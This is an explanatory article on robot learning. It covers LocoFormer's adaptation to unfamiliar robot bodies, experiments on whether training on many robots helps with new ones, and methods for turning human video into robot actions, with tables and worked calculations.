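The 1 stands for the current segment. This is the longest possible reach, and the network has direct access to much less. On a real robot, the software stores at most 2 × 128 − 1 = 255 steps of results per layer, or about five seconds. Older information is available only if a layer has passed it on in its results.

Training also treats the stored results of the previous segment as fixed. An update can improve how the policy uses these results without calculating how to make the results themselves more useful, which saves a lot of computation. When a new episode begins with another body, a mask blocks access to everything before that episode, so the policy can't use one robot's history to control another.

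Skild AI wrote in its September 2025 post that this kind of learning takes "milliseconds to minutes". With the settings in the example, a fall would drop out of memory within 18 seconds. The robot might still keep its improved gait, because by then the memory would be full of successful steps on the same body. Neither the post nor the paper gives details of a case where adaptation took minutes.

### Ten unfamiliar robots in simulation

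Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated versions of ten real robots, none of them in its training set. They ran each robot in 1,000 environments with rough ground and strongly randomized physics, and measured how far it got towards a random goal. The scores show average progress rather than success rates, with 1 meaning the robot reached the goal. In the table, "practice" means that LocoFormer controlled the robot for five seconds before the test, with its weights fixed.

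| Robot | LocoFormer, no practice | LocoFormer, 5 s practice | Told its body, short memory | GRU | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (humanoid) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| H1 (humanoid) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| GR1 (humanoid) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| TRON1 (biped) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Berkeley Humanoid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
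| A1 (quadruped) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Spot (quadruped) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| ANYmal C (quadruped) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| TRON1-W (wheeled) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Go2-W (wheeled) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Liu and colleagues trained a separate specialist policy on each of the ten robots. On average, LocoFormer came within 0.03 of these specialists without practice and within 0.01 with practice. This is the paper's most impressive result, because a general policy could easily have been mediocre on every robot.

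The effect of practice is clearest on TRON1, a two-legged robot with no ankle joints to help it balance. LocoFormer scored 0.87 on it at first and 0.96 after five seconds of practice. In an example from the paper, the robot falls in the early trials and walks steadily by the fourth.

Most runs probably went very well and a few went very badly, which the average doesn't show. If every run had either reached the goal or failed immediately, an average of 0.87 would come with a standard deviation of 0.34, close to the 0.31 that Liu and colleagues report. After practice, the same calculation gives 0.20, and they report 0.18. Practice therefore probably cut the bad runs from roughly one in eight to one in 25, which matters more to a customer than a slightly better average.

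This comparison is also good evidence that the memory works across trials, because the weights, the robot and the kind of test are the same in both columns and only the five seconds of earlier experience differ. Practice made little difference for most of the other robots, since they were already close to the maximum.

The result for the policy in the fourth column of the table is harder to interpret because that policy differs from LocoFormer in two ways. It received a description of the robot's body but had a memory of only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds, while LocoFormer had a long memory and no description. The gap between 0.78 and 0.96 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Separating the two effects would also require a policy with neither the description nor the long memory, and one with both, which might well beat LocoFormer.

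TRON1 also accounts for much of that gap. Without it, the policy with the description averages 0.86 and LocoFormer 0.97. The policy with the description slightly outperforms LocoFormer on the A1 and almost matches it on the G1 and Spot. A description seems to be nearly enough for some ordinary robots. It is unclear why it helped so little on TRON1. The description may have been poorly suited to robots without ankles, or the policy may have needed more time to balance the robot.

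The GRU did worst, although Liu and colleagues trained it the same way as LocoFormer. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a network that keeps its memory in a fixed-size list of numbers and updates it at every step, whereas a transformer can go back to individual earlier steps. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues found a similar difference in image recognition in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They showed networks 99 labelled examples of a new task, then tested them on another image. A transformer got 74 percent right on tasks made from handwritten digits, while an LSTM, a close relative of the GRU, got 25 percent. In their experiments, memory size limited how well a network learned from examples more than the number of weights did.

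Still, the GRU's result of 0.37 doesn't show that GRUs are unsuitable. Duan and colleagues used one in RL². When theirs did worse than the Gittins index on the 50 slot machines, they trained the same kind of network to copy the index, and it then did equally well. The network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. The GRU in the LocoFormer comparison may have had the same problem, and different training might have helped.

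Liu and colleagues also tested LocoFormer on generated robots with twice the randomization used in training. They varied how much practice it got, ran 50,000 episodes for each amount, and measured how long the robots stayed up during a six-second run. Robots in all four categories stayed up longer when LocoFormer had more practice. This suggests LocoFormer can adapt somewhat beyond its training range, though these robots came from the same generator as the training set.

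The researchers then examined the output of the network's second layer while it controlled four types of humanoid in 4,096 runs. The average output was similar for all four types during the first second, but by five seconds it had separated into one cluster per type. The network was evidently responding to differences between the bodies, which fits the idea that it infers which body it is controlling. Showing that it relies on these clusters would require altering the layer's output and checking whether the gait changed.

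### Locked knees, stilts and cut legs

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on four physical Unitree robots: the G1 and H1 humanoids, the Go2 quadruped, and its wheeled version, the Go2-W. They also stood both quadrupeds up on their hind legs. The team had not trained the policy on any of these robots and did no tuning beforehand.

In several tests, the team changed the robot's body while it was moving. When they locked one of the Go2's knees in software, the robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking after two to three seconds. The generator had produced no three-legged robots. When they locked the Go2-W's wheels while it was rolling, it began to walk. When they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling, which uses less energy. The policy also adjusted its gait when they added weight.

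In other tests, the robot's body was unusual from the start. On stilts that made its legs longer relative to its body than any in training, the robot took a few unsteady steps, then changed the timing and placement of its feet and walked steadily. In the harshest test, the team cut off the robot's lower legs, which removed four joints. At first it only stepped on the spot, but later it swung its thighs in large arcs and moved forwards on what remained of its legs. According to Skild AI, a specialist controller flipped the robot over in the same situation.

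The paper's main text puts the recovery from cut legs at seven to eight seconds, as Skild's post does, but the caption to the pictures puts it at "tens of seconds". The two times may describe different runs, or different stages of the same run. Eight seconds would fit within the 18-second memory in the paper's example, but 30 seconds would not.

The team tested learning between trials by having a Go2 robot stand on its hind legs. The robot had no ankle motors, and each leg touched the ground at a single point, so it had hardly any time to find its balance. It fell in the first trial. The team kept the record of that attempt in memory and started again, and in the third trial the robot walked steadily, even when they pushed it or loaded it with weights.

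The robot may have learned from its falls, but a policy with no memory between trials and a one-in-three chance of success each time would also succeed by the third attempt in about 70 percent of cases. Repeating the test with the memory erased after every fall would settle whether the robot learned. In their survey *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of comparison, which changes the evidence available to the policy while keeping other conditions matched, to see whether its behaviour changes appropriately. The TRON1 experiment comes close to this in simulation, and it makes it more plausible that the Go2 learned from its falls.

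None of the real-world cases comes with a number of trials or a success rate, so it's unclear whether a robot would recover from a locked knee often enough to be useful in a warehouse or would need someone nearby to pick it up.

*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports success counts for a single policy controlling robots with two, three or four working legs on a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes, steps and uneven ground. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished without a fall, an emergency stop or help from the operator. The policy succeeded in 20 of 20 runs on four legs, 20 of 20 on three and 9 of 10 on two. In a three-legged configuration it had not trained on, it succeeded in 7 of 10, and the failures came from the swinging foot catching on branches or raised edges. With only ten runs, the true success rate for that configuration could be anywhere from about 35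 to 93 percent.

The test was easier than LocoFormer's in some respects, because PolyMorph had trained on both real robots and receives a description of the body. PolyMorph also uses a GRU to track recent movements, which is another reason not to dismiss GRUs. LocoFormer has the advantage when a leg fails without warning, but there is no similar count of its real-world runs.

### From adapting to controlling any robot

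Skild AI argues that a policy trained on a single robot memorizes a solution for that robot, while one trained on 100,000 robots "cannot cheat by memorizing, it must learn to adapt". It also says the way to make machines reliable is to build a model that controls "all bodies".

Experiments by Kirsch and colleagues support the first part of the argument. They made thousands of image-recognition tasks by scrambling pictures of digits and shuffling their labels. With few training tasks, the network memorized them and gained nothing from new examples. With more, it used the examples to recognise which of its training tasks it was facing. A network learned tasks it had never seen only if it was large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks. A hundred thousand robots is well above that number, although robots and scrambled digits are too different for the threshold to apply directly.

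LocoFormer improved with practice on TRON1, a robot it had never trained on, so it can't have just memorized a gait for each robot. But a policy can adapt well within a family of bodies and still fail outside it. The network in Kirsch's experiments, which had learned how to learn, got 74 percent right on new digit tasks, 62 percent on pictures of clothing, and 19 percent on colour photographs of ten kinds of object, where guessing would get 10 percent. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole drop, because photographs are hard to learn from 99 examples with any method.

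Liu and colleagues point out two differences between LocoFormer's test robots and the generated ones. The Berkeley Humanoid's hips have two tilted joint axes, while the generated bipeds have at most one, and some of the G1's joint axes are offset forwards or backwards in ways the generator doesn't produce. LocoFormer scored 0.98 and 0.96 on these robots without practice. The stilts and the three-legged gait were also outside the training range.

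However, these are changes to familiar designs. The ten simulated robots all belong to the generator's four categories, and the damaged robots began as ordinary quadrupeds. The paper includes no test on a category left out of training, such as testing on bipeds after training only on quadrupeds, and no test on a six-legged robot or a snake. Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that LocoFormer can control "any kind of robot body", but their abstract's phrase, "previously unseen legged and wheeled robots", fits the evidence better.

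*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that researchers have often trained such policies on narrow sets of tasks that differ in only a few parameters, and that even a broadly trained policy may meet tasks outside its range. LocoFormer's training was much broader, but its range still has limits. In simulation, Oh and colleagues tested a policy trained on quadrupeds weighing between 11 and 52 kilograms. On an unfamiliar 70-kilogram quadruped, it missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.12 metres per second, about as little as on familiar robots. On one weighing 2.5 kilograms, it missed by 0.25. They conclude that their policy is reliable only within the range of bodies covered in training.

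### What it would take to go beyond walking

LocoFormer only controls walking and rolling. The paper describes no camera input, so the policy seems to detect steps and slopes by contact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations, the cost of training and the need to design the range of robots by hand.

Training LocoFormer took 500 times as much computing as training a specialist, or 0.005 times as much for each of its 100,000 training robots. The per-robot figure is a little flattering, since nobody needs controllers for 100,000 imaginary robots. A company that only wants to run ordinary, undamaged machines would have to own about 500 different types before LocoFormer took less computing than separate specialists. The better argument for the extra computing is that the specialists Liu and colleagues tried usually failed when the body changed a lot. The team also trained smaller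 versions with fewer processors, and these still showed clear signs of adaptation. One of them, a six-layer network, took 28 hours to train.

They reply that the method is general and should work for other skills wherever simulation can supply enough data. This is reasonable, because nothing in the objective or the memory is specific to legs, and RL² used the same principle for slot machines and mazes. A simulated arm could practise with weak motors, long fingers or a stuck wrist in much the same way.

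Having to define the range of training robots by hand may be a bigger obstacle for arms than for legs. For their manipulation policy OmniAct, Fan and colleagues generated arms from distributions meant to produce realistic robots, but 84.4 percent of the candidates failed because their parts collided with each other. Of the rest, 97.5 percent failed a test of whether they could grasp objects, which left about four usable arms per thousand. They could still generate robots on a large scale by discarding the failures, so the problem is solvable, but it takes more than varying leg lengths. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models might eventually design the training tasks automatically.

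Manipulation also involves a greater variety of tasks. LocoFormer has only one task, moving at the commanded speed without falling, and the same reward suits nearly every robot with legs or wheels. Huang and colleagues distinguish between adapting to how a body or object responds and learning what the task requires from instructions or a demonstration. LocoFormer does only the first. An arm with a stuck wrist could use the same ability to find another way to hold a plate, but it would still have to learn from another source that the plate belongs in the rack.

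## Whether training on more bodies helps with new ones

LocoFormer trained on about 100,000 generated robots, and Skild AI credits that variety for the policy's ability to adapt. To test the idea, researchers have to train the same kind of policy on different numbers of robots and try each version on robots it has never controlled. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Robots with different bodies face many of the same control problems.
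2. A model that has to control enough of them can't memorize a solution for each, so it learns what the solutions have in common.
3. What it learns carries over to bodies outside the training set.
4. Adding bodies therefore helps more with new robots than adding data from a few familiar ones.

Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Two robots may have little in common in their joint commands, and a large network could memorize hundreds of separate solutions. What it learns may transfer only to robots similar to those it trained on, or extra bodies may stop helping after the first few dozen. The argument also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to collect a few hours of data on the new robot.

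### A thousand walking robots

The most direct test comes from *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*. The researchers wrote a program that generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods (six-legged robots). The program varied the size of the body and its parts, the number of knee joints in each leg and how far the joints could turn. Within each class, it kept mass distribution, joint damping and motor type the same.

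The team set aside a random 20 percent of the robots for testing. They trained separate policies on 5, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the rest, and scored each policy π by its average total reward on the test robots:

J_test(π) = E_e E_τ [ Σ_t R_e(s_t, v_t, a_t) ]

Here e is a test robot and τ is one run with that robot. R_e is the reward at step t for taking action a_t in state s_t when the commanded velocity is v_t. The hypothesis is that J_test rises with the number of training robots.

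The researchers first trained a specialist for each robot by reinforcement learning, which took five days on 160 graphics cards and more than two trillion simulated steps. Each specialist then walked for 600 steps in 4,096 parallel simulations, producing about 2.5 million examples per robot and two billion in all. The researchers trained a single network on these examples to imitate the specialists, a method called behaviour cloning. The network used the URMA design, so it received a description of every joint.

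Within each class, training on all the robots instead of 5 percent of them could double the reward on unseen robots. For quadrupeds and hexapods, the gains levelled off at around 100 training robots. Humanoids kept improving up to the full set of about 280, probably because they are harder to balance. The "law" is so far a rising curve based on six training-set sizes, and its plateau may depend on how the training robots were generated. The generator varied so few properties that 100 quadrupeds may already cover most of the useful combinations. LocoFormer's generator also varied mass and joint order, so its policy may have needed more robots.

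Each added robot came with its own recordings, so the number of bodies and the amount of data rose together. To separate the two effects, the team kept only 5 percent of the training robots, about 40, and gave the network more recordings of each. Performance was close to its peak at four times the original amount of data, and further recordings made hardly any difference. Adding bodies raised the average reward on a test set of all three classes from 18 to nearly 30.

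This is good evidence that, for walking, adding new bodies helps more than adding data from old ones. The comparison somewhat favours new bodies, because the extra recordings show the same specialists doing the same thing, whereas another thousand hours with a real arm would usually include new objects and rooms.

The policy trained on all three classes also earned two to five times as much reward on the mixed test set as policies trained on one class. A policy trained only on hexapods is bound to do badly when two thirds of the test robots belong to other classes, so this result doesn't show that training on hexapods helps a network control quadrupeds. A fairer comparison would test the combined policy and a quadruped-only policy on quadrupeds alone.

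When the researchers plotted the network's internal signals, they clustered by robot class, and within each class by number of knees. The researchers concluded that the learned features generalize mostly within a class and that patterns across classes are less clear. A network that had learned three separate ways of walking would produce a similar plot.

The team also ran the policy trained on all 817 training robots on two real machines, with no further training. Unitree's Go2 quadruped walked steadily on grass, cobblestones and gravel. The H1 humanoid walked on a flat laboratory floor, but less well than the Go2, and its sideways steps were slower than in simulation. When the researchers limited the movement of the Go2's right rear knee, the robot held that leg further back and limped without losing its balance. It is unclear how severe this limit was, because the main text describes a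 cut to 20 percent of the joint's range and a caption describes a cut of 20 percent. The training set contained robots built much like both machines, and the paper gives no success counts for the real runs.

### Pooling recordings from robot arms

Most evidence about arms, by contrast, comes from teleoperated recordings made on whatever robots laboratories own. These recordings cover few bodies, and the tasks, rooms and camera positions also differ from robot to robot, so it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

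Open X-Embodiment, released in 2023, was the first very large collection of this kind. Skild's Deepak Pathak is one of its many authors. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the collection put data on 527 skills, from 22 robots at 21 institutions, into a standard format. The collaborators trained the RT-1 network on the pooled data and called the result RT-1-X. In four of five settings where a laboratory had little data, RT-1-X did better than the laboratory's original method. Where a robot had plenty of its own data, RT-1-X did no better than an RT-1 trained only on that data.

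The collection was also less varied than its list of robots suggests. More than 85 percent of the real recordings come from four types of robot, according to Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025), in *OXE-AugE*. Most of the individual datasets also show one robot in one fixed setting, so a network may learn to associate a certain kitchen with a certain arm. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) objects more broadly that researchers don't know what transfers when they add data from other robots. Its experiments therefore examine camera viewpoint, gripper shape and robot appearance separately.

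Ji and colleagues changed the arm in existing robot recordings while keeping the task and room the same. Their software cuts the robot out of each video frame and fills in the background. It then moves a simulated model of another arm so that its gripper follows the recorded path, and pastes this arm into the picture. If the new arm can't reach part of the path, the software tries different positions for its base, and discards the recording if none works. They applied this to 16 of the Open X-Embodiment datasets, producing versions with up to nine robots each and more than 4.4 million recordings in total.

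They first tested the method in simulation, on five tasks with 200 demonstrations each from a Franka arm. Policies trained only on the Franka did poorly on four other arms. Adding pasted-in recordings of one more arm helped somewhat with the arms still missing from the data, and adding recordings of three arms helped substantially more, for all four test arms. In many cases, a policy trained without the test arm did about as well as one trained only on pasted-in recordings of that arm. Training on more arms also made the policy more robust on the original Franka when the researchers changed the lighting or covered part of the image.

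The real-world tests used two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, fine-tuned on data originally recorded with a small WidowX arm. Each model then attempted four tasks on a Franka arm, such as putting a carrot on a plate, with ten trials per task and gripper. Fine-tuning on the full set of pasted-in arms raised average success by 24 percent for OpenVLA and 45 percent for π0, compared with fine-tuning on the unaltered recordings. With a modified gripper that had coloured pads, OpenVLA succeeded in 75 percent of trials and π0 in 82 percent.

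Only the modified gripper was new in the tests, and it was on a familiar arm. The Franka with its standard gripper was one of the pasted-in robots, although the paper's abstract calls the tested combinations of robot and gripper "previously unseen".

These experiments support adding bodies more directly than Open X-Embodiment did, because the underlying demonstrations stay the same. But they mostly vary how the robot looks. The policies output gripper movements, and the method assumes that every arm can do the task in the same way with a similar gripper. Ji and colleagues suspect that the network learns to attend to the gripper's position relative to the object and ignore the arm's colour and shape. That would be useful for a company that changes arm suppliers, but it's much easier to learn than moving a heavier arm or using a five-fingered hand.

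### Three robots at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind tested transfer between less similar machines. Its first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, needed fine-tuning for each new body. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes training the model on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, then adapting it to a pair of Franka arms and to Apollo, a full-size humanoid with five-fingered hands. After fine-tuning, it averaged 63 percent success on the Franka tasks.

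Its successor controls all three types of robot with the same weights, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The report attributes this to a new architecture and training recipe called Motion Transfer, which is supposed to give the model a shared understanding of movement across robots. The report doesn't explain the recipe in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

The comparisons are more informative. The team trained versions on data from a single robot, on data from all three, and on data from all three with Motion Transfer. They alternated between versions when testing on the same real robots, which reduces the risk that a change in lighting or a worn gripper favours one version. One benchmark used only tasks for which another robot had supplied all the data. The single-robot versions did poorly on it, and the version with both pooled data and Motion Transfer did significantly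 better, in completed tasks as well as partial progress.

How much the other robots helped depended on how much data a robot already had:

| Robot | Its own data | Effect of adding other robots' data | Effect of Motion Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | large amount | small by itself | made the added data more useful |
| Two Franka arms | moderate amount | helpful | increased the benefit |
| Apollo humanoid | little | largest gain of the three | less pronounced |

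The humanoid gained most from the other robots' data even though it resembled them least, probably because it had little data of its own. RT-1-X showed the same pattern. But Motion Transfer, the part meant to find what the bodies have in common, helped the humanoid less than it helped the arms. The team suggests it may work less well when bodies are very different.

This is fairly strong evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot to another. It doesn't show whether a skill would transfer to a new robot, because all three robots were in the training data. Three are also too few to show whether training on more would help.

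### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms for the job

A striking result for manipulation comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model with about five billion weights, trained on data from many robots, human video and the web. The researchers tested it on folding T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Most of the folding data came from a smaller robot with two lightweight arms, and none came from the UR5e pair.

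The model had trained on the UR5e pair doing other tasks, so only the combination of robot and task was new. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π0.7* (2026) calls the UR5e pair one of the most underrepresented robots in the training data. Its arms are much longer and heavier than the smaller robot's, stand at the sides of the table, and have relatively imprecise grippers.

The model succeeded in 80 percent of attempts and earned 85.6 percent of the available points for progress. For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced teleoperators to fold a shirt with the UR5e arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots but had never folded shirts with this one. Each had three attempts and no warm-up. They succeeded in 80.6 percent of attempts and earned 90.9 percent of the progress points.

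The people were making their first attempts on an awkward machine and would presumably improve with an afternoon's practice, so the result doesn't show that the model is as good as an expert. With only 30 human attempts, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives exactly 80.6 percent, so the count may be slightly off.) The paper doesn't state the number of robot attempts. It also doesn't compare the model with one trained on shirt-folding data from the UR5e, which would show how much the lack of that data lowers performance.

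Still, the way the robot folded suggests that it did more than copy. On the smaller robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. In another task, the small robot held a bag open with one hand and filled it with the other, while a single UR5e arm reached in from above. If different bodies need different movements for the same job, they must share something more abstract, such as which edge of the shirt to grasp and where it should end up.

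Ai and colleagues also compared joint commands with gripper positions in earlier models and found that gripper positions gave no clear advantage in transfer between robots.

Other tests covered a range of differences between robots. All the models the team compared could set a table on one robot after training on data from several other types. When the only data for packing a backpack or stacking food containers came from the UR5e pair, the older π0.5 did very poorly on the smaller robot, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well. π0.7 did far better than the other models at putting shirts into a bag with a single UR5e arm when the data came from the small two-armed robot. These tests used different tasks, so some transfers may have been harder partly because the tasks themselves were harder.

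π0.7 is therefore good evidence that skills carry over between arms, but it doesn't show that training on more bodies was the reason. None of the experiments varies the number of robot types. Part of the success came from a separate image model with 14 billion weights, which draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The pictures improved folding significantly, and that model had learned from web images and human video as well as robots. The paper does include a test of variety, in which removing the 20 percent of robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20 percent. But that concerns the variety of tasks.

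Data from the robot that will do the task is also usually more useful than data from a different one. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a test in which researchers recorded 400 demonstrations of clearing a table with a UR5 arm, about seven and a half hours, and then ran the task on an ARX arm. The UR5 data helped, but less than data from the ARX itself.

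### When other robots' data hurts

Adding training data from other robots can also make a policy worse, which researchers call negative transfer. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements for walking, using 16 simulated robots: nine quadrupeds, six bipeds and a hexapod. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and their rewards, without trying any actions itself. In principle, it can learn from the good parts of poor recordings.

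They trained a policy for each robot separately, then one policy on all 16 together. They did this once with recordings of fully trained walkers, and once with a mixture in which 70 percent came from the early, clumsy phase of training. These are some of the total rewards:

| Robot | Good data, alone | Good data, together | Mostly poor data, alone | Mostly poor data, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
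| Go2 (quadruped) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger (quadruped) | 53.0 | 52.9 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| ANYmal B (quadruped) | 49.8 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| H1 (humanoid) | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| G1 (humanoid) | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| NAO (humanoid) | 83.6 | 83.4 | 91.6 | 86.4 |
| Average of all 16 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

Sharing a policy across robots made almost no difference when the training data was good. When most of the data was poor, sharing greatly improved the performance of several quadrupeds but severely worsened that of two humanoids that had walked well when trained alone. These gains and losses largely offset each other, so the average fell by less than two points.

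Abe and colleagues blame conflicts inside the shared network. The data from each robot pulls the weights in some direction, its gradient g. For two robots i and j, the similarity of the directions is

C = ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_j‖)

C is 1 when the data from two robots would change the model in the same direction during training, and negative when the changes would conflict. Conflicts became more common with more poor-quality data and more kinds of robot. The quadrupeds had many similar robots whose training updates agreed with theirs, while the humanoids had few.

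This explanation is plausible but incomplete. NAO and another small humanoid lost only about 5 percent, and the H1's average similarity to the other robots was no lower than the average for all 16. ANYmal B, whose average was lower than the H1's, lost nothing. The researchers still improved results by up to 39.8 percent by grouping robots with similar bodies and updating the network one group at a time.

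Labelling the data may also help. When Ai and colleagues trained on all their laundry recordings instead of only the best 30 percent, performance could get worse. It kept improving if each recording was labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, which let the model learn from clumsy folding without reproducing it. They tested this on data of mixed quality, not on conflicts between robots, but it may still apply there because Abe and colleagues saw the severe damage only when poor data and many bodies were combined.

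But good demonstrations don't always prevent the problem. When Suzuki and colleagues trained π0.5 on the Franka Panda and SO101 arms together, average success with the Panda in simulation was 10.0 percent, compared with 19.7 percent after training on the Panda alone. With their joint descriptions, success was 21.3 percent after training on both arms and 47.4 percent after training on the Panda alone. The researchers extended the two-arm run so that the Panda received the same amount of training in both cases. Success with the SO101 stayed at roughly 20 to 25 percent.

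The team updated only the part of the network that produces movements, about 430 million weights, and a policy with more trainable weights might have done better. In the same study, π0.5 reached 66.3 percent on the Panda tasks when the team trained the whole network on eight times as much Panda data. Several things changed at once, but the result suggests that ordinary data from one robot can matter more than a clever description of its body.

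Choosing which data to add can matter as much as collecting it. *X-Diffusion* (2025) found that methods that mix in human demonstrations often did worse than training on robot data alone, unless they left out movements the robot couldn't perform.

### From arm to arm, and from quadruped to hand

Most of the successes with manipulation involve similar robots. Every robot in the π0.7 experiments has arms with simple two-fingered grippers, so a recording of one gripper's path is already close to a usable instruction for another robot. *Physical AI* describes a system called UMI, in which a person performs the task with a handheld gripper and no robot, and different arms can then follow the recorded path. Differences in the arms' reach, weight and camera view still matter, but the task and the way of holding the object can stay much the same.

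A quadruped and a robotic hand have much less in common. A leg and a finger are both chains of joints that push against surfaces, and both controllers have to cope with slipping and slow motors. But the quadruped has to keep its balance while moving at a commanded speed, and the hand has to turn or hold an object without dropping it. They also have different sensors and measures of success. Training on both might teach a network to work out from recent movements how its motors respond, which is roughly what LocoFormer does. It is much less clear that thousands of hours of walking would teach it anything about holding a plate.

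None of the experiments with arms or walking robots settles this question. The generated robots all walked, and even among them the shared patterns were clearest within a class. CrossFormer trained on both walking and manipulation, but its average results don't settle it either.

A direct test would train three policies on the same hand data, adding nothing to the first, data from other hands to the second, and an equal amount of quadruped data to the third. Testing all three on a new hand would show whether adding data from any kind of body helps, or only data from similar bodies. Skild trains on quadrupeds, humanoids and arms, so it probably has most of the data for such a comparison, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

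## How video of people can be turned into robot actions

When a robot learns from another robot's recordings, those recordings at least include the commands behind each movement. A video of a person picking up a kettle includes none. People already do nearly every job that a robot company would like to automate, and they film a lot of it, but developers who want to use the footage have to make up for four gaps:

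- There are no action labels, which would give the movement a robot should make at each moment.
- Forces and touch don't show.
- An ordinary camera doesn't measure exact distances.
- The person's body doesn't match the robot's.

The mismatch between human and robot bodies, called the embodiment gap, involves more than the number of fingers, and even a perfect record of the hand's path would not solve the problems it causes. A person usually hooks four fingers under a kettle's handle, so the handle rests on them and can't drop. A gripper with two flat jaws has to pinch the handle from the sides, so friction alone holds the kettle up, and the kettle may swing when the arm tilts it to pour. The robot's arm also has a different reach and top speed. Its camera may sit on the wrist, and its images show a metal arm where the training video showed skin.

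### Head cameras and YouTube

Egocentric video comes from a camera worn by the person doing the task, usually on the head. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, that it often shows the hands and objects close up and events in the order they happen. Researchers make some of these recordings specifically for training and add measurements that ordinary video lacks, such as the 3D hand poses in the EgoDex collection.

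Internet video is far more plentiful but harder to use. A cooking video may show the kettle from across the room, cut away as the hand closes around the handle, or run at double speed. Usually nobody knows what lens the camera had, which makes distances harder to work out. Skild AI counts headcam footage and YouTube's instructional videos as parts of one huge dataset, but a method that works on headcam footage may fail on YouTube videos.

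Researchers have five main ways of getting from either kind of video to robot actions, and many systems combine them:

| Method | Input | Training target | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tracking and retargeting | Video of a hand, plus the robot's dimensions | The hand's path, converted into robot movements | Wrong distances, lost contact |
| Affordances | A picture of the scene | Where people touch an object and how their hand then moves | Right place, unsuitable grasp |
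| Latent actions | Two frames from a video | A short code that helps rebuild the later frame | The code describes the camera's movement |
| Video prediction | The current picture and an instruction | Future frames, plus robot actions where available | A plausible future that the robot can't produce |
| Joint training | Human and robot recordings in one format | Movements of the hand or gripper | Equal numbers with different physical effects |

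### Tracking the hand and copying its path

Hand-tracking software finds the hand in each frame and fits a 3D model of its joints and surface. A simplified calculation shows where the distance comes from. Suppose a hand reaching for a kettle is W = 8 cm wide and spans w = 96 pixels, and the camera's focal length is f = 600 pixels. Things look smaller in proportion to their distance Z, so

Z = f × W / w = 600 × 0.08 / 96 = 0.5 m

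The 8 cm width is an assumption, because a small hand nearby can look the same in a single picture as a large one further away. If the hand is really 10 percent wider, it is 55 cm away, and a robot using the estimate will close its gripper 5 cm short of the handle. A wrong focal length causes a similar error. If the focal length were 720 pixels, the same picture would mean the hand was 60 cm away. Measuring the hand one pixel too narrow adds only half a centimetre to the estimated distance.

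Depth cameras avoid the problem by measuring distance directly, but most existing video comes from ordinary cameras. With a head-mounted camera, the hand also seems to move whenever the person turns their head. A tracker called HaWoR therefore estimates the camera's path and fills in the hand's movement while it is out of view. Wang and colleagues warn that tracking errors and drift can end up in the action labels, so the robot learns them as if they were part of the task.

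The next step is retargeting, which converts the hand's movement into one the robot can make. For a two-jaw gripper, software can place the gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and use inverse kinematics to find joint angles for the arm. The distance d between the fingertips sets the gripper's opening g. Say the fingertips are 11 cm apart during the reach and 3 cm apart on the handle, and the gripper opens to at most 8 cm. Two simple rules are

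g = min(d, 8), which gives 8 cm and then 3 cm

g = 8 × d / 11, which gives 8 cm and then 2.2 cm

Both rules look reasonable, but they produce different grips. The handle is 3 cm thick, so under the first rule the jaws touch it and stop without squeezing. Under the second, their target is 0.8 cm narrower than the handle. If the gripper's motor acts like a spring, pushing with 10 newtons for every centimetre the jaws fall short of their target, each jaw presses with about 8 newtons. That force comes from the engineer's choice of formula, not from the video.

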